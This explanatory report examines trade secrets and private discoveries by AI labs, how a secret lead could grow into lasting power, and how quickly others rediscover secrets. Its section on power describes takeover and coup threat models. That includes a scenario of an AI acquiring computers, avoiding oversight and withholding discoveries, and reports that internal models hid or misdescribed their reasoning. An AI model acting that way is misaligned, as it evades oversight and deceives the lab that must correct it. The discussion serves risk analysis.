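Neither of the main American trade secret statutes says that a person must have created the information. Brookings' *Can AI systems create trade secrets that no human is aware of* argues that a secret can qualify even before anyone knows about it, though the owner must be able to describe it to sue. Sprankling adds a practical reason for protecting secrets that AI creates. Owners don't register trade secrets, and nobody can tell from the information who or what produced it, so if the law protected only secrets created by people, companies could lie about how theirs were created.

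It is uncertain how far this will push companies towards secrecy, since the evidence is mostly lawyers' advice. Wright reports that American trade secret cases rose by 25 percent within a year of a 2016 federal law and have since passed 1,200 a year, but these figures don't measure how many inventions companies chose not to patent. Secrecy is a poor substitute for patents on most drugs, because a competent chemist can usually identify the molecule in a pill. So if patents on AI-designed drugs turn out to be unreliable, companies may develop fewer such drugs. Quinn (2026), in *The Patent Disclosure Trap*, warns that AI could weaken the economic foundation of drug discovery even as it helps to find new medicines. The push towards secrecy is probably strongest for manufacturing processes that a company might otherwise have patented, because it can use them out of sight inside its own factories.

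### Secrets that other people's AI can find

AI may also destroy trade secrets, because the law does not protect information that others could easily have worked out. Sprankling describes a fireworks company whose list of likely customers counted as a secret partly because compiling it had taken hundreds of hours of cold calls. An AI system might now produce a similar list quickly. If judges start to ask what AI could work out, instead of what a person could, the company might lose its protection before any rival had made the list. The lawyer John Marsh said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* (2026) that he and many other lawyers think customer lists are "on borrowed time" as trade secrets. The law firm DLA Piper expects defendants to feed patents, publications and even redacted court documents into AI models to show that a claimed secret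 was easy to discover.

Legal protection for a secret may depend on which model found it. Avery Williams, another lawyer whom Bloomberg interviewed, thought it would be hard to protect something a man in his basement could produce with Claude. He saw a team of scientists using their own specially adapted model as "a totally different story". Sprankling similarly expects that an owner may have to prove that no publicly available system would give the same answer to a similar prompt. If they are right, a frontier lab that withholds its best model also strengthens its legal claim to what that model finds, though the claim would weaken as public models caught up.

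Judges could instead decide that using AI to uncover a secret is improper even when each step is legal. In 1970, a federal appeals court held that photographing a half-built DuPont factory from an aeroplane could be an improper way to learn its secret process, even though flying over the site was legal. Another appeals court considered a bot that collected more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. It did not decide whether this was improper, but held that it could be even though the quotes were public.

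Sprankling thinks judges will eventually accept AI as a fair way to learn secrets, just as they would probably accept aerial photographs today. Hrdy is less sure. She and two colleagues found evidence that judges and jurors are more likely to find wrongdoing if the defendant used AI. The lawyer Sarah Tishler told Bloomberg that people in the 1990s had also expected the internet to destroy trade secrets, but it only made owners work harder to protect them.

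### What AI companies keep to themselves

In May 2025 Google gave an unusually exact account of an AI discovery it had been using privately. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that AlphaEvolve, its system for improving algorithms, had found a better rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres. Google had used the rule for over a year, and it recovered an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity worldwide. According to VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, the rule reduces the number of "stranded" machines, which have run out of one resource, such as memory, but have others to spare.

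Google may have stayed silent to test the rule rather than to keep an advantage. Outsiders probably lost little by waiting, since few run data centres like Google's. If this is typical of what companies keep private, commercial secrecy does little harm. Google Cloud now promotes AlphaEvolve to its customers, who can try it on their own problems and measure the improvement. This avoids Arrow's paradox, because Google can sell the means of making discoveries without showing buyers any of its own.

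The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers had to convince several colleagues before publishing. Former employees said the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. Six months is long compared with the pace of AI research, though much shorter than the 20-year term of a patent. A patent, however, requires its owner to publish the method.

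*On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post from 2025, recounts the newspaper's findings and makes a more serious accusation, that frontier labs may be hoarding safety research. It suggests that a lab might do this to be known as the only safe one, or to be ready before its rivals when regulation tightens. A lab might also hide a safety technique it considers too expensive to use, because publishing it would invite people to ask why the lab wasn't using it.

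There is fairly good evidence that labs keep some safety research internal, but little evidence about why. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished and that it should do more to publish it. Leo Gao, who worked there, said that most of its research on existential risk was published. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance to publishing work that drew attention to such risks. Two Anthropic researchers said that their company generally let them publish, but that teams weighed the usefulness of a paper against the effort of writing it. Lack of time could explain much of the gap, as the post itself says. Another possible reason is that some of the work could help people misuse AI or build more capable systems.

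The commercial case for secrecy is weaker for safety research than for most other discoveries. A lab that publishes a faster training method helps its competitors and gives up its own advantage. Publishing a way to stop models deceiving their users may also lose the lab some customers, but everyone, including the lab, is safer when its competitors use the method. Some techniques improve both safety and commercial performance, so it is hard to write a rule that requires labs to publish safety research but lets them keep other research secret.

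### The Chamberlens' forceps

The Chamberlens, a family who practised midwifery and surgery in England, kept obstetric forceps secret for more than a century. One of them, probably Peter Chamberlen the Elder, developed the instrument around 1600. Its curved blades fit around a baby's head and allow the operator to pull the baby out when labour has stopped. Other practitioners in that situation often had to use hooks, which killed the child if it was still alive, or watch the mother die. The family attended queens and grew rich. According to later accounts, they carried the forceps in a covered box and blindfolded the mother so that nobody would see them.

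In 1670 Hugh Chamberlen, a member of a later generation, went to Paris to sell the secret of the forceps. He faced Arrow's paradox, because he could not show the forceps to a buyer without revealing the secret. François Mauriceau, the leading French obstetrician, proposed a test on a woman whose pelvis was so badly deformed that he thought delivery impossible. Chamberlen worked behind a closed door for about three hours and failed, and the woman died. He went home without a sale. The test was poor because a useful instrument could easily fail in such an extreme case.

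Chamberlen later translated Mauriceau's textbook into English. In the preface he told readers that his family could deliver babies safely where others used hooks, and he apologised for not explaining how. He wrote that his father and brothers also made their living from the secret, and that he could not publish it without harming them. Other English practitioners published descriptions of forceps in the 1730s. Nobody can count the mothers and children who died in the meantime. Forceps also do harm when used without skill, so earlier publication would have caused some deaths as well as saving many lives.

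The Chamberlens earned their income from the few hundred or few thousand births they could attend, while publishing would have benefited women all over Europe, who could not pay the family for it. Critics of commercial secrecy object that this gap between private return and public good is widest for the most important discoveries. Arrow found a similar gap even when the inventor has perfect legal protection. Suppose a product costs $60 to make and competing firms sell 40,000 a year at that price. Each dollar cut from the price would raise sales by 1,000. An inventor who lowers the cost to $50 can charge the firms a royalty of $10 a unit and earn $400,000 a year. Giving the invention away would have been worth $450,000 a year to the public, so the inventor collects 89 percent of its potential value.

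Now suppose the invention cuts the cost to $10. The most profitable royalty is then $45, which brings in about $2 million a year, but free use would have been worth $3.25 million, so the inventor's share falls to 62 percent. Arrow tentatively concluded that markets are biased against major inventions. He expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, whose value lies mostly in what other people build on it. When a company keeps a basic finding secret, most of the harm to later research also falls on others. Heidi Williams measured that harm for Celera's genes.

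Defenders of commercial secrecy can reply that the inventor still earns five times as much from the major invention as from the minor one, so companies have good reason to look for important discoveries even if they collect a smaller share of the benefit. Without any protection, they might not look at all, and there would be nothing to publish. This reply is strong for new materials and industrial processes, where somebody has to pay for the search and years of development. It is weaker for the forceps, because a surgeon facing a difficult delivery already had a strong reason to try something new. Even if the family did need a reward, a few decades of exclusive use would surely have been enough.

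Arrow wanted governments and nonprofits to pay for more research, as they already did for most basic science. They could also buy important secrets from their owners and publish them. Hugh Chamberlen was willing to sell, and a fair trial on several ordinary obstructed births would have shown what his instrument could do. The same might work for a company with a valuable theorem or a better way to make AI safe, but only if the government knows the company has it.

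## The case that private discoveries could give lasting power

A government can't buy a company's secret, or make the company share it, unless it knows the secret exists. This troubles people who worry more about what many hidden discoveries could add up to than about any single one. In the scenario they describe, a frontier lab has a model better than anything it sells, and keeps some of the model's discoveries to itself. Some of these speed up the lab's own research, so it builds its next model sooner than its rivals can, and that model makes more discoveries. The lead grows until the people who control the lab have economic, military or political power that nobody else can contest, partly because nobody outside the lab saw it building up.

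The most extreme outcome is a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defined in 2014 as enough technological and other advantages to achieve "complete world domination". EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that this depends on the holder's situation, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because a ruler has to be safe from every attack that others can already make or might invent. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it still could not dictate to the Soviet Union.

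A secret lead could do serious harm even if it fell well short of letting anyone rule the world. A company that can undercut every competitor in several industries might be very hard to remove, and so might a president who can read all of his opponents' messages.

### Models that only their makers can use

Labs have always used new models themselves before selling them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls this internal deployment and collects the few public examples. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee said that in May 2022 the company already had a model as capable as ChatGPT, which came out that November. Labs use some of this time for safety testing, which AI Frontiers considered good.

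Stix and colleagues expected labs to hold models back for longer once the models could do the work of AI researchers. A lab with a few hundred researchers might then add the equivalent of tens of millions more. It could benefit more from using the model than from selling access, which would also give rivals the same help. The company Safe Superintelligence has said that its only product will be a superintelligent AI, so it will probably not release any weaker models it builds along the way.

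By November 2026, fear of what their models might do once released had given labs another reason to keep them private. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, drew on more than two dozen sources. They said that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use or stop training new ones.

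Mills also described how a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproven for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped to produce hundreds of other mathematical results. So labs do have private models that make major discoveries. Outsiders know only about the discoveries that labs chose to publish, and can't tell how many others there are.

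A lab that withholds a model for safety but keeps using it gains a private advantage, whether or not it wants one. Anthropic told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Some people want labs to keep their most capable models internal and give outsiders access through products for business, science and mathematics. Scientists could then benefit from the models' answers, but the labs would presumably decide which questions they could ask.

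### How a lead grows, and when it stops

Suppose one lab needs three months to reach the point where the leading lab is now. The leader discovers a way to do research 20 percent faster and keeps it secret. Every month it does 1.2 months' worth of work while the follower does one, so the lead grows by 0.2 months each month. After a year it is 3 + 12 × 0.2 = 5.4 months. If the follower obtains the secret after six months, the lead stops growing at 4.2 months, because both labs now work at the same speed.

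Even the figure of 4.2 months overstates the leader's gain, because it measures work at the old speed. The follower is now faster too and can do that work in 3.5 months. Six months of successful secrecy have therefore lengthened the follower's wait from 3 months to 3.5, so one secret of this size does not give anyone lasting power.

The lead lasts only under stronger assumptions. The leader might keep finding new secrets as the old ones leak, and so stay 20 percent faster. Or its speed might increase with its lead, because a lab that is further ahead has better AI to do its research. But the follower can close part of the gap by copying, such as by reading what the leader publishes, studying its products and hiring its staff.

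If *L* is the lead in months, *g* the leader's speed advantage, and *c* the share of the gap the follower closes each month by copying, the lead changes at a rate of *g* − *cL* per month. The table starts from a three-month lead. In the last three rows, *g* is *L*/15, so it starts at 20 percent and rises as the lead grows.

| Leader's speed advantage | Share of gap closed by copying each month | Lead after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
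|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20% | None | 5.4 months | 7.8 | 10.2 |
| Always 20% | 5% | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Grows with the lead | None | 6.7 | 14.9 | 33.1 |
| Grows with the lead | 5% | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Grows with the lead | 10% | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

When the advantage is constant, any steady copying limits the lead. If the follower closes 5 percent of the gap each month, the limit is 0.2 / 0.05, or four months, however long the leader keeps making discoveries. When the advantage grows with the lead, the lead grows without limit if the follower closes less than about 6.7 percent of the gap each month, and disappears if the follower closes more. With no copying, the leader in this case is working more than three times as fast as the follower by the end of the third year.

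Secrecy matters in this model mainly because it reduces copying. To increase its lead, a lab has to make new discoveries faster than its old ones leak, even if none stays secret forever. Nobody has published good measurements of either rate for frontier labs.

Stix and colleagues give a more dramatic hypothetical example. They assume that better algorithms currently cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance to a third each year, and that a lab's AI raises this yearly improvement from threefold to ninefold. The lab would then make a year's progress in six months. (They call this tripling the rate of progress, but it only doubles the speed, since tripling the speed would give a 27-fold improvement each year.) A leader working at double speed would extend a three-month lead to 15 months in one year. It could also use each new model to help develop the next, so its speed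 might keep rising.

### Leads when everyone speeds up

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project might come to dominate even if AI develops gradually. A common objection is that many competitors will be close behind the leader, and that they will buy or steal its technology and form coalitions against it if it becomes too strong. Kokotajlo used "soft takeoff" to mean, roughly, that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. At ten times the speed, a three-year lead covers as much change as 30 years did then, and an army with weapons 30 years ahead of its enemy's has an enormous advantage.

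Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that within a few months he had realised one of his key arguments was "importantly flawed", because a general acceleration also shortens leads. If better AI makes both labs in the example five times as fast, the follower can do three months' worth of work in about 18 days. To keep a lead of three calendar months, the leader would have to get five times as far ahead. That is very hard if nine tenths of the new ideas it uses are public and so available to its rivals.

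A leader therefore has to make a large share of the progress itself and keep that share private. Until recently, AI research was more open. Chatham House notes that Google engineers invented the Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, and shared it openly. Google might have gained a long lead by keeping it secret, although someone else might have found something similar.

### Knowledge that others do not know they lack

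Epistemic power comes from knowing what others do not, or from controlling what they can learn. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats it as one of five kinds of power, alongside economic power, power over the stories people believe, authority that people accept as legitimate, and physical force. The paper describes epistemic power as "upstream" of other kinds because knowledge can help its holder trade profitably, steer government policy or choose military targets.

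A secret discovery is harder for other people to respond to than wealth is. Suppose a mining company's AI works out that there is a large copper deposit under a farm. The farmer knows that the company is richer than he is, so he may hire a lawyer and ask for more money. But because he doesn't know about the copper, he may still sell at the ordinary price of farmland and never learn that he had something to bargain over. Similarly, voters can't demand that a company share a discovery nobody has heard of, the way they can demand a tax on fortunes they read about.

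Even a short period of exclusive knowledge can produce lasting wealth. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) gives the example of someone who is the first to know that an important new technology has become feasible and trades on that knowledge. The trader keeps the profit even though the knowledge soon becomes public.

In one way, though, unequal knowledge is easier to end than unequal wealth, because the holder of a secret can share it and still have it. Even announcing that a secret exists reduces the inequality, because people are worst off when they don't know there is anything to ask about. Until December 2026, most banks had no particular reason to ask whether an AI lab could attack their encryption. After the warnings, they could question their suppliers and lobby for rules.

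The concern is greatest for discoveries that a holder can use inside its own computers, such as better ways to train AI. Using other discoveries, for example by digging a mine or running drug trials, may reveal them.

### From a private lead to power over others

Stix and colleagues think a lab with a large enough lead could outcompete human-run companies in almost any industry it chose to enter. It could run as many copies of its AI workers as its computers allowed, day and night. Regulators might be too slow to respond, and the lab's human employees would have less influence, because a strike would do little harm to a company that hardly needs them. Outsiders might also notice too late. They can usually see a company building data centres or buying large amounts of electricity, but a lab can become far more capable by improving its software on the computers it already has.

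The law does little to help outsiders with this. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that regulators' powers mostly begin when a company releases a system, so governments and the public generally lack basic information about how labs use AI internally. AI Frontiers wrote in August 2025 that policymakers were "flying blind". The US government now knows more, if VandeHei's account of the NSA examining unreleased models is right. But the public has to rely on the NSA, which tells it very little.

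A private lead could also give a company abilities that normally only states have. Stix and colleagues mention sophisticated intelligence analysis and advanced cyberweapons, and the unpublished attacks on encryption may be an early example. A company might gain political power without planning to if a government came to depend on its AI for military or diplomatic decisions and had no alternative.

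Someone might also seize power deliberately. In one of Stix and colleagues' scenarios, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's newest system. They use it to write persuasive messages, find people's psychological weaknesses and plan complicated schemes. A traditional coup needs many people, any of whom can refuse to take part or warn others, but AI might do much of their work.

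*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns of three dangers: AI systems that are loyal only to the head of an institution, AI systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a small group having exclusive access to the most useful capabilities. Secret discoveries are most relevant to the third. If several organisations have equally good AI, they can use it to detect and resist a plot, but a group whose methods nobody else knows may not face that opposition.

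An AI system, rather than a person, might gain the power. Stix and colleagues imagine a lab that tells an AI system to improve AI research. The system learns that it gets better results by acquiring more computers and avoiding oversight, and each success reinforces this behavior. If it also does most of the lab's research, it could make discoveries that it doesn't report. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it. Such behavior falls far short of a takeover, but it suggests that a lab may not know everything its models have found.

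The events of 2026 suggest that a state is more likely than a company to end up with lasting power. When the NSA reportedly asked the labs to stop their cryptography research, at least some of it probably stopped. The government has courts and soldiers and can block a company's products, and a lab would need remarkable secrets to overcome those powers. A government that obtained the labs' discoveries and kept them from everyone else would already have them. People who fear lasting dominance therefore have reason to be uneasy about Altman's proposal that the government decide who sees what, even if they trust the government more than OpenAI.

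### Limits on computing power

One objection to the claim that secrets can produce a growing lead is that progress in AI may depend more on computing power than on ideas, because researchers have to test ideas by training models. If a research project spends 80 percent of its time waiting for experiments to run, an AI that does everything else five times as fast reduces the total time by only 16 percent, which makes research about 19 percent faster. An AI researcher that seemed revolutionary would then give its owner no more than the modest advantage in the worked example.

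Bostrom thought it unclear whether computing power or algorithms would be the main constraint on AI progress. Computing power is spread over many countries, anyone with enough money can buy it, and governments can control it to some extent. Algorithmic breakthroughs made in secret are more "lumpy, stochastic, and local", so a small group is more likely to get far ahead through one than by controlling most of the world's computers. If computing power is the main constraint, influence over AI should more closely follow existing wealth and political power.

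Supporters can reply that ideas and computing power multiply each other. A training method that needs half as much computing power has the same effect as doubling a lab's chips. Some secrets also reduce the number of experiments a lab has to run, for instance by helping it predict which ones will fail. A company might also gain a lasting lead from computing power alone if its profits let it keep buying more than its rivals. That would be a different problem from secret discoveries, but easier to notice because data centres are very large.

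### Many small improvements

Another objection is that AI advances through thousands of small improvements, so no single secret matters much. Each lab has its own collection of improvements, and a lab that lacks one can usually find another. This is a good reason to doubt that one brilliant idea would let somebody take over the world.

Small secrets add up. Forty methods that each make research half a percent faster together make it 22 percent faster. Many small secrets may also be harder to lose than one large one. If an employee leaves for a rival and can reproduce ten of the forty methods, the rival's research becomes only about 5 percent faster. AI agents that run constantly might be especially good at finding such improvements, since many are too small to be worth a week of a human researcher's time.

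Bostrom's analysis suggests that secrecy favors large groups. If every developer works in secret and has to make all the necessary discoveries itself, a group twice as large as another has more than twice the chance of being first. If developers share their ideas and only one final insight is missing, the larger group has only about twice the chance, so small groups have a better chance of winning. The objection therefore makes it less likely that an unknown inventor will gain lasting power through a secret, but it doesn't make this less likely for a large lab.

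### What insiders know

People outside the labs may also overestimate how much the labs keep hidden. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck gives a median guess that a frontier lab's private information is about as useful as seeing 2.5 months into the future. Lab employees Buck asked gave similar answers.

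The figure is so low for several reasons. Employees see only their own company's secrets, and not all of those. Labs have tended to release models fairly soon after finishing them, because otherwise competitors would overtake them. Models that anyone can download are not far behind the labs' own, even though their developers have less computing power and worse data. This suggests that the labs have few important secret methods. Buck thinks the best insider knowledge is about how companies train their models to behave safely and whether their leaders can be trusted.

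The post mentions some important secrets. OpenAI kept o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for about ten months. It was also secretive about the training method, though Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew it. Anthropic and OpenAI both knew the rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of training data before Google DeepMind published it in its work on a model called Chinchilla. Rivals had found the rule separately, which supports the view that secrets of this kind do not last.

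The estimate of 2.5 months measures how useful the information would be to a well-connected safety researcher who already hears a lot of gossip, not how much money or military power it could bring. Most legislators would presumably gain more from seeing inside a lab. The estimate also leaves out the advantage of using unreleased models for research, which Buck counts separately. The argument for lasting power depends mostly on that advantage.

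The success of downloadable models is also weaker evidence than it looks. As Buck acknowledges, their developers probably trained them partly on the output of the labs' models, so the models can perform well even if their developers don't know the labs' methods. If the labs stopped selling access to their best models, followers would lose one of their main ways of copying. That could move an industry from the table's row with 10 percent copying to the row with 5 percent, and a lead that had been shrinking would start to grow.

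Buck expects the insiders' advantage to shrink at first and perhaps become much larger later. A lab that is clearly ahead because AI does its research would be under less pressure to release anything. Each month would also bring more progress, so being two months behind could make much of an outsider's work irrelevant. When Buck wrote this, labs were still releasing most models quickly. Mills's report that Anthropic and OpenAI have far stronger models than they sell suggests this has begun to change, though safety worries seem to be a larger reason than a comfortable lead.

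### Openness and the ability to pause

Publishing everything could prevent a leader from using secrecy to pull away. OpenAI was founded partly for this reason. Elon Musk, one of the founders, said in 2015 that if everyone has AI powers, no small set of people can have "AI superpower". Bostrom agreed that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI, but he thought it would also make the race to build advanced AI closer, which has its own dangers.

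A leader in a close race could lose its lead by pausing to make its AI safe. Bostrom imagines a developer that needs six extra months to make a finished system safe. If its lead is three months and its rival keeps working, it will end the pause three months behind. With the 5.4-month lead from the worked example, it would end less than three weeks behind, and with a lead of more than six months it could stay in front. The leader might also want to use a safe but slower version of its AI, which it can do only if nobody is close enough to overtake it. As with the unilateralist's curse, each extra competitor makes it more likely that somebody will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

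A private lead can therefore make the world safer if its holder uses the extra time to take precautions. AI Frontiers suggests also letting security companies use the newest models to repair software before attackers can get those models. But outsiders have to trust the holder to do these things instead of using the time to get further ahead. Some employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits before safety.

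Bostrom favoured partial openness, in which a lab is open about its safety methods and goals and lets outsiders help with its safety work and supervise its plans. This would leave the lab some of its technical lead while making that lead harder to misuse.

Kokotajlo has since proposed much greater openness between countries. Lawfare describes *AI 2040*, a policy roadmap he wrote with many co-authors, in which the United States and China are extremely transparent about their AI research so that neither feels it has to race. Like Bohr's open world, this plan depends on both sides taking part. Each could copy the other's methods, so neither could build a large secret lead, and each could see whether the other had paused.

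## How soon would someone else make the same discovery?

How soon someone else makes the same discovery affects both how much a secret lead is worth and how long withholding an attack protects people. Sociologists and historians have argued about rediscovery for a century, and security researchers have tried to measure it for software flaws. Most of their evidence comes from a time when only people made discoveries. The few cases from 2026 suggest that rediscovery now takes weeks or months instead of years, at least among labs with similar models.

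### Discoveries that several people made

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the American social scientists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, for example, and Darwin and Wallace both thought of natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas believed that an invention becomes more or less inevitable once its ingredients exist and people want it, as the steamboat did once there were boats and steam engines.

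In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that discoveries made independently by two or more scientists, which he called multiples, are the normal case, and that discoveries made only once need explaining. Many single discoveries are interrupted multiples. A chemist who is halfway to a result reads that someone else has published it and drops the work, leaving no trace of having been close. Merton and Elinor Barber studied 264 multiples in detail. Two scientists had made the discovery in 179 of them, three in 51, and four or more in 34. About a fifth of the multiples fell within a single year, but in about a third the discoveries were at least ten years apart.

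If a discovery is kept secret, rivals who might have stopped after hearing about it keep working on the problem, because they don't know it has been solved.

In the 18th century, when there were very few physicists, Henry Cavendish made two discoveries that he didn't publish and that others took about 12 and 46 years to match. He measured how the force between electric charges weakens with distance in the early 1770s, and Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published the same law in 1785. In 1781 Cavendish worked out what physicists now call Ohm's law, which Georg Ohm published in a book in 1827.

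A list of multiples leaves out every discovery made only once, so it can't tell the holder of a secret what proportion of discoveries other people repeat. In 1963 the historian Derek de Solla Price suggested thinking of discoveries as 1,000 apples on a tree, with 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one at random. On average, 368 apples have no hand on them, 368 have one, 184 have two, 61 have three, and 19 have more. In this model, several people can make the same discovery by chance, without the discovery being inevitable.

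The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how often scientists repeat real discoveries. Merton and Barber's 51 triples and 179 doubles are about what chance would produce if each possible discovery had 0.86 finders on average. In that case, scientists would have made only a little over a third of their discoveries more than once. The estimate assumes that every discovery is equally easy and that historians notice doubles as readily as triples, and neither is likely to be true. It also leaves out interrupted searches, so it probably understates how often others would rediscover a secret.

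It can also be hard to tell whether two people found the same thing. The historian Thomas Kuhn looked at twelve scientists credited with discovering the conservation of energy between 1830 and 1850, and concluded that they had said rather different things. A rival who finds something similar to a secret discovery may not be able to do as much with it. But a rival who wants to read someone's messages can use any attack that works.

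### Thirty years of secret cryptography

Cryptography offers better evidence, because intelligence agencies kept their discoveries secret and the dates of several later came out. The best-known case began at GCHQ, the British codebreaking agency, in the late 1960s. James Ellis was looking for a way to avoid delivering secret keys to huge numbers of military users. Nearly everyone assumed that a sender and receiver had to share a secret before they could communicate safely. Ellis then read an American wartime report about a telephone scrambler in which the receiver added noise to the line and then subtracted it. An eavesdropper heard mostly noise, yet the speaker needed no secret. Ellis realised that the receiver of a written message might also help encrypt it. In January 1970 he showed that such a system was possible in principle, but he couldn't find a practical one.

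Clifford Cocks, a young number theorist, joined GCHQ in 1973 and heard about the problem a few weeks later. He solved it in about half an hour. In his scheme, the receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and announces the product. The sender turns the message into a number, raises it to a very high power, divides by the product, and sends only the remainder. Anyone who knows the two primes can recover the message, but nobody else knows a fast way to do it.

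Malcolm Williamson, a colleague of Cocks, looked for a mistake in Cocks's idea and found another method instead. He wrote up a first version in January 1974 and a simpler one in August 1976. The simpler version lets two strangers agree on a secret number in public. Suppose Alice and Bob use the public numbers 2 and 11. Alice secretly picks 3, calculates 2^3 = 8, and sends 8. Bob secretly picks 4, calculates 2^4 = 16, and sends the remainder after dividing by 11, which is 5. Alice then raises Bob's 5 to the power 3, and Bob raises Alice's 8 to the power 4. When they divide their results by 11, both get a remainder of 4, which is their shared secret. With numbers hundreds of digits long, an eavesdropper who has seen both messages has no known practical way to calculate the secret on an ordinary computer.

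Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published this method in November 1976, three months after Williamson wrote his note. In 1974 Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had thought of a different way for strangers to agree on a key. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found RSA, which is nearly the same as Cocks's scheme. GCHQ kept its work secret until December 1997, a month after Ellis died. It seems to have gained little from its lead, because the computers of the early 1970s were too slow to make the methods convenient.

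IBM and the NSA kept a more useful secret for longer. In the early 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became DES, the American encryption standard, and its designers already knew of an attack now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker takes two messages that differ in a few chosen places, gets the victim's system to encrypt both, and compares the results. In a real cipher, some differences between the results turn up slightly more often than chance would produce, and after enough pairs this reveals parts of the key. IBM chose the tables inside DES to resist the attack. DES designer Don Coppersmith explained in 1994 that IBM had kept the technique secret after talks with the NSA, which already knew about it and wanted to preserve an American advantage. Eli Biham and Shamir published it in 1990. It worked well against FEAL, a Japanese cipher from 1987 whose designers had evidently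 not heard of it.

The last case involved a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. A hash function is secure only if nobody can find two files with the same fingerprint. The NSA designed one, now called SHA-0, and NIST published it as a standard in 1993. Two years later NIST replaced it with SHA-1, which added one small operation. The NSA said this corrected a flaw but did not say what the flaw was. In 1998 the French cryptographers Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux published an attack that worked on SHA-0 but not on SHA-1. It could find two files with the same fingerprint in about 2^61 steps, instead of the expected 2^80.

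| Discovery | Known in secret | Published by others | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 6 years 10 months |
| Encryption using the product of two primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | About 3½ years |
| Agreeing on a key by raising numbers to powers | Williamson, January 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 2 years 10 months |
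| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM and the NSA, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | At least 16 years |
| The flaw in SHA-0 | NSA, by 1995 | Chabaud and Joux, 1998 | At least 3 years |

Five cases are too few for an average to mean much, and they are biased in both directions. The table measures the time until somebody published, but a Soviet or French agency could have made any of these discoveries earlier and kept them secret too. The table also leaves out any discoveries the agencies are still hiding, some of which may have stayed secret much longer.

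Even with hints, outsiders took years to make these discoveries. Anyone could study the tables in DES from the mid-1970s, and many cryptographers suspected that the NSA had some hidden reason for them, but outsiders took about fifteen years to work it out. The hint was far stronger with SHA-0. Outsiders knew there was a flaw and could see exactly which operation repaired it, but they still needed three years to find it. Very few academics worked on such problems then. Codebreakers who read the American warnings of December 2026 have a vaguer clue than Chabaud and Joux had, but they may have thousands of AI agents to follow it up.

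### The half-life of a software flaw

Software flaws are numerous enough for researchers to estimate how often someone else finds a secret one. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied more than 200 flaws that a private group had found and kept secret between 2002 and 2016. They estimated that outsiders find and publish about 5.7 percent of the flaws in such a stockpile in a year.

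If the chance *p* of rediscovery is the same every year, the chance that no one rediscovers a secret within *t* years is (1 − *p*)^*t*. The half-life is the value of *t* that makes this one half, so it equals ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *p*). At 5.7 percent a year, the half-life is 11.8 years.

Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris reached a much higher figure in the same year, in *Taking Stock*. They searched more than 4,300 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system, and OpenSSL for cases where different people had reported the same one. They concluded that between 15 and 20 percent of flaws are found by a second person within a year, which gives a half-life of 4.3 years at 15 percent and 3.1 years at 20 percent.

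The two teams counted different things. RAND's flaws came from skilled specialists who had picked them because they were useful for attacks and perhaps because others were unlikely to notice them. Ablon and Bogart could also see only rediscoveries that somebody made public, so a flaw that a foreign agency had found and kept secret would have looked to them like one that nobody else knew. Herr and his colleagues could see private reports to the software's owners, but the owners were repairing the flaws, which left much less time for anyone to find them again.

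A second measurement in the RAND study is closer to the higher estimates. Ablon and Bogart followed each flaw from its discovery and found that a quarter became public within about a year and a half, while another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. A constant rate would have to be about 17 percent a year to match the first figure and 14 percent to match the second. The often-quoted 5.7 percent comes from measuring the stockpile one interval at a time. A holder who planned around the half-life it implies, 11.8 years, would probably have been too confident even before AI.

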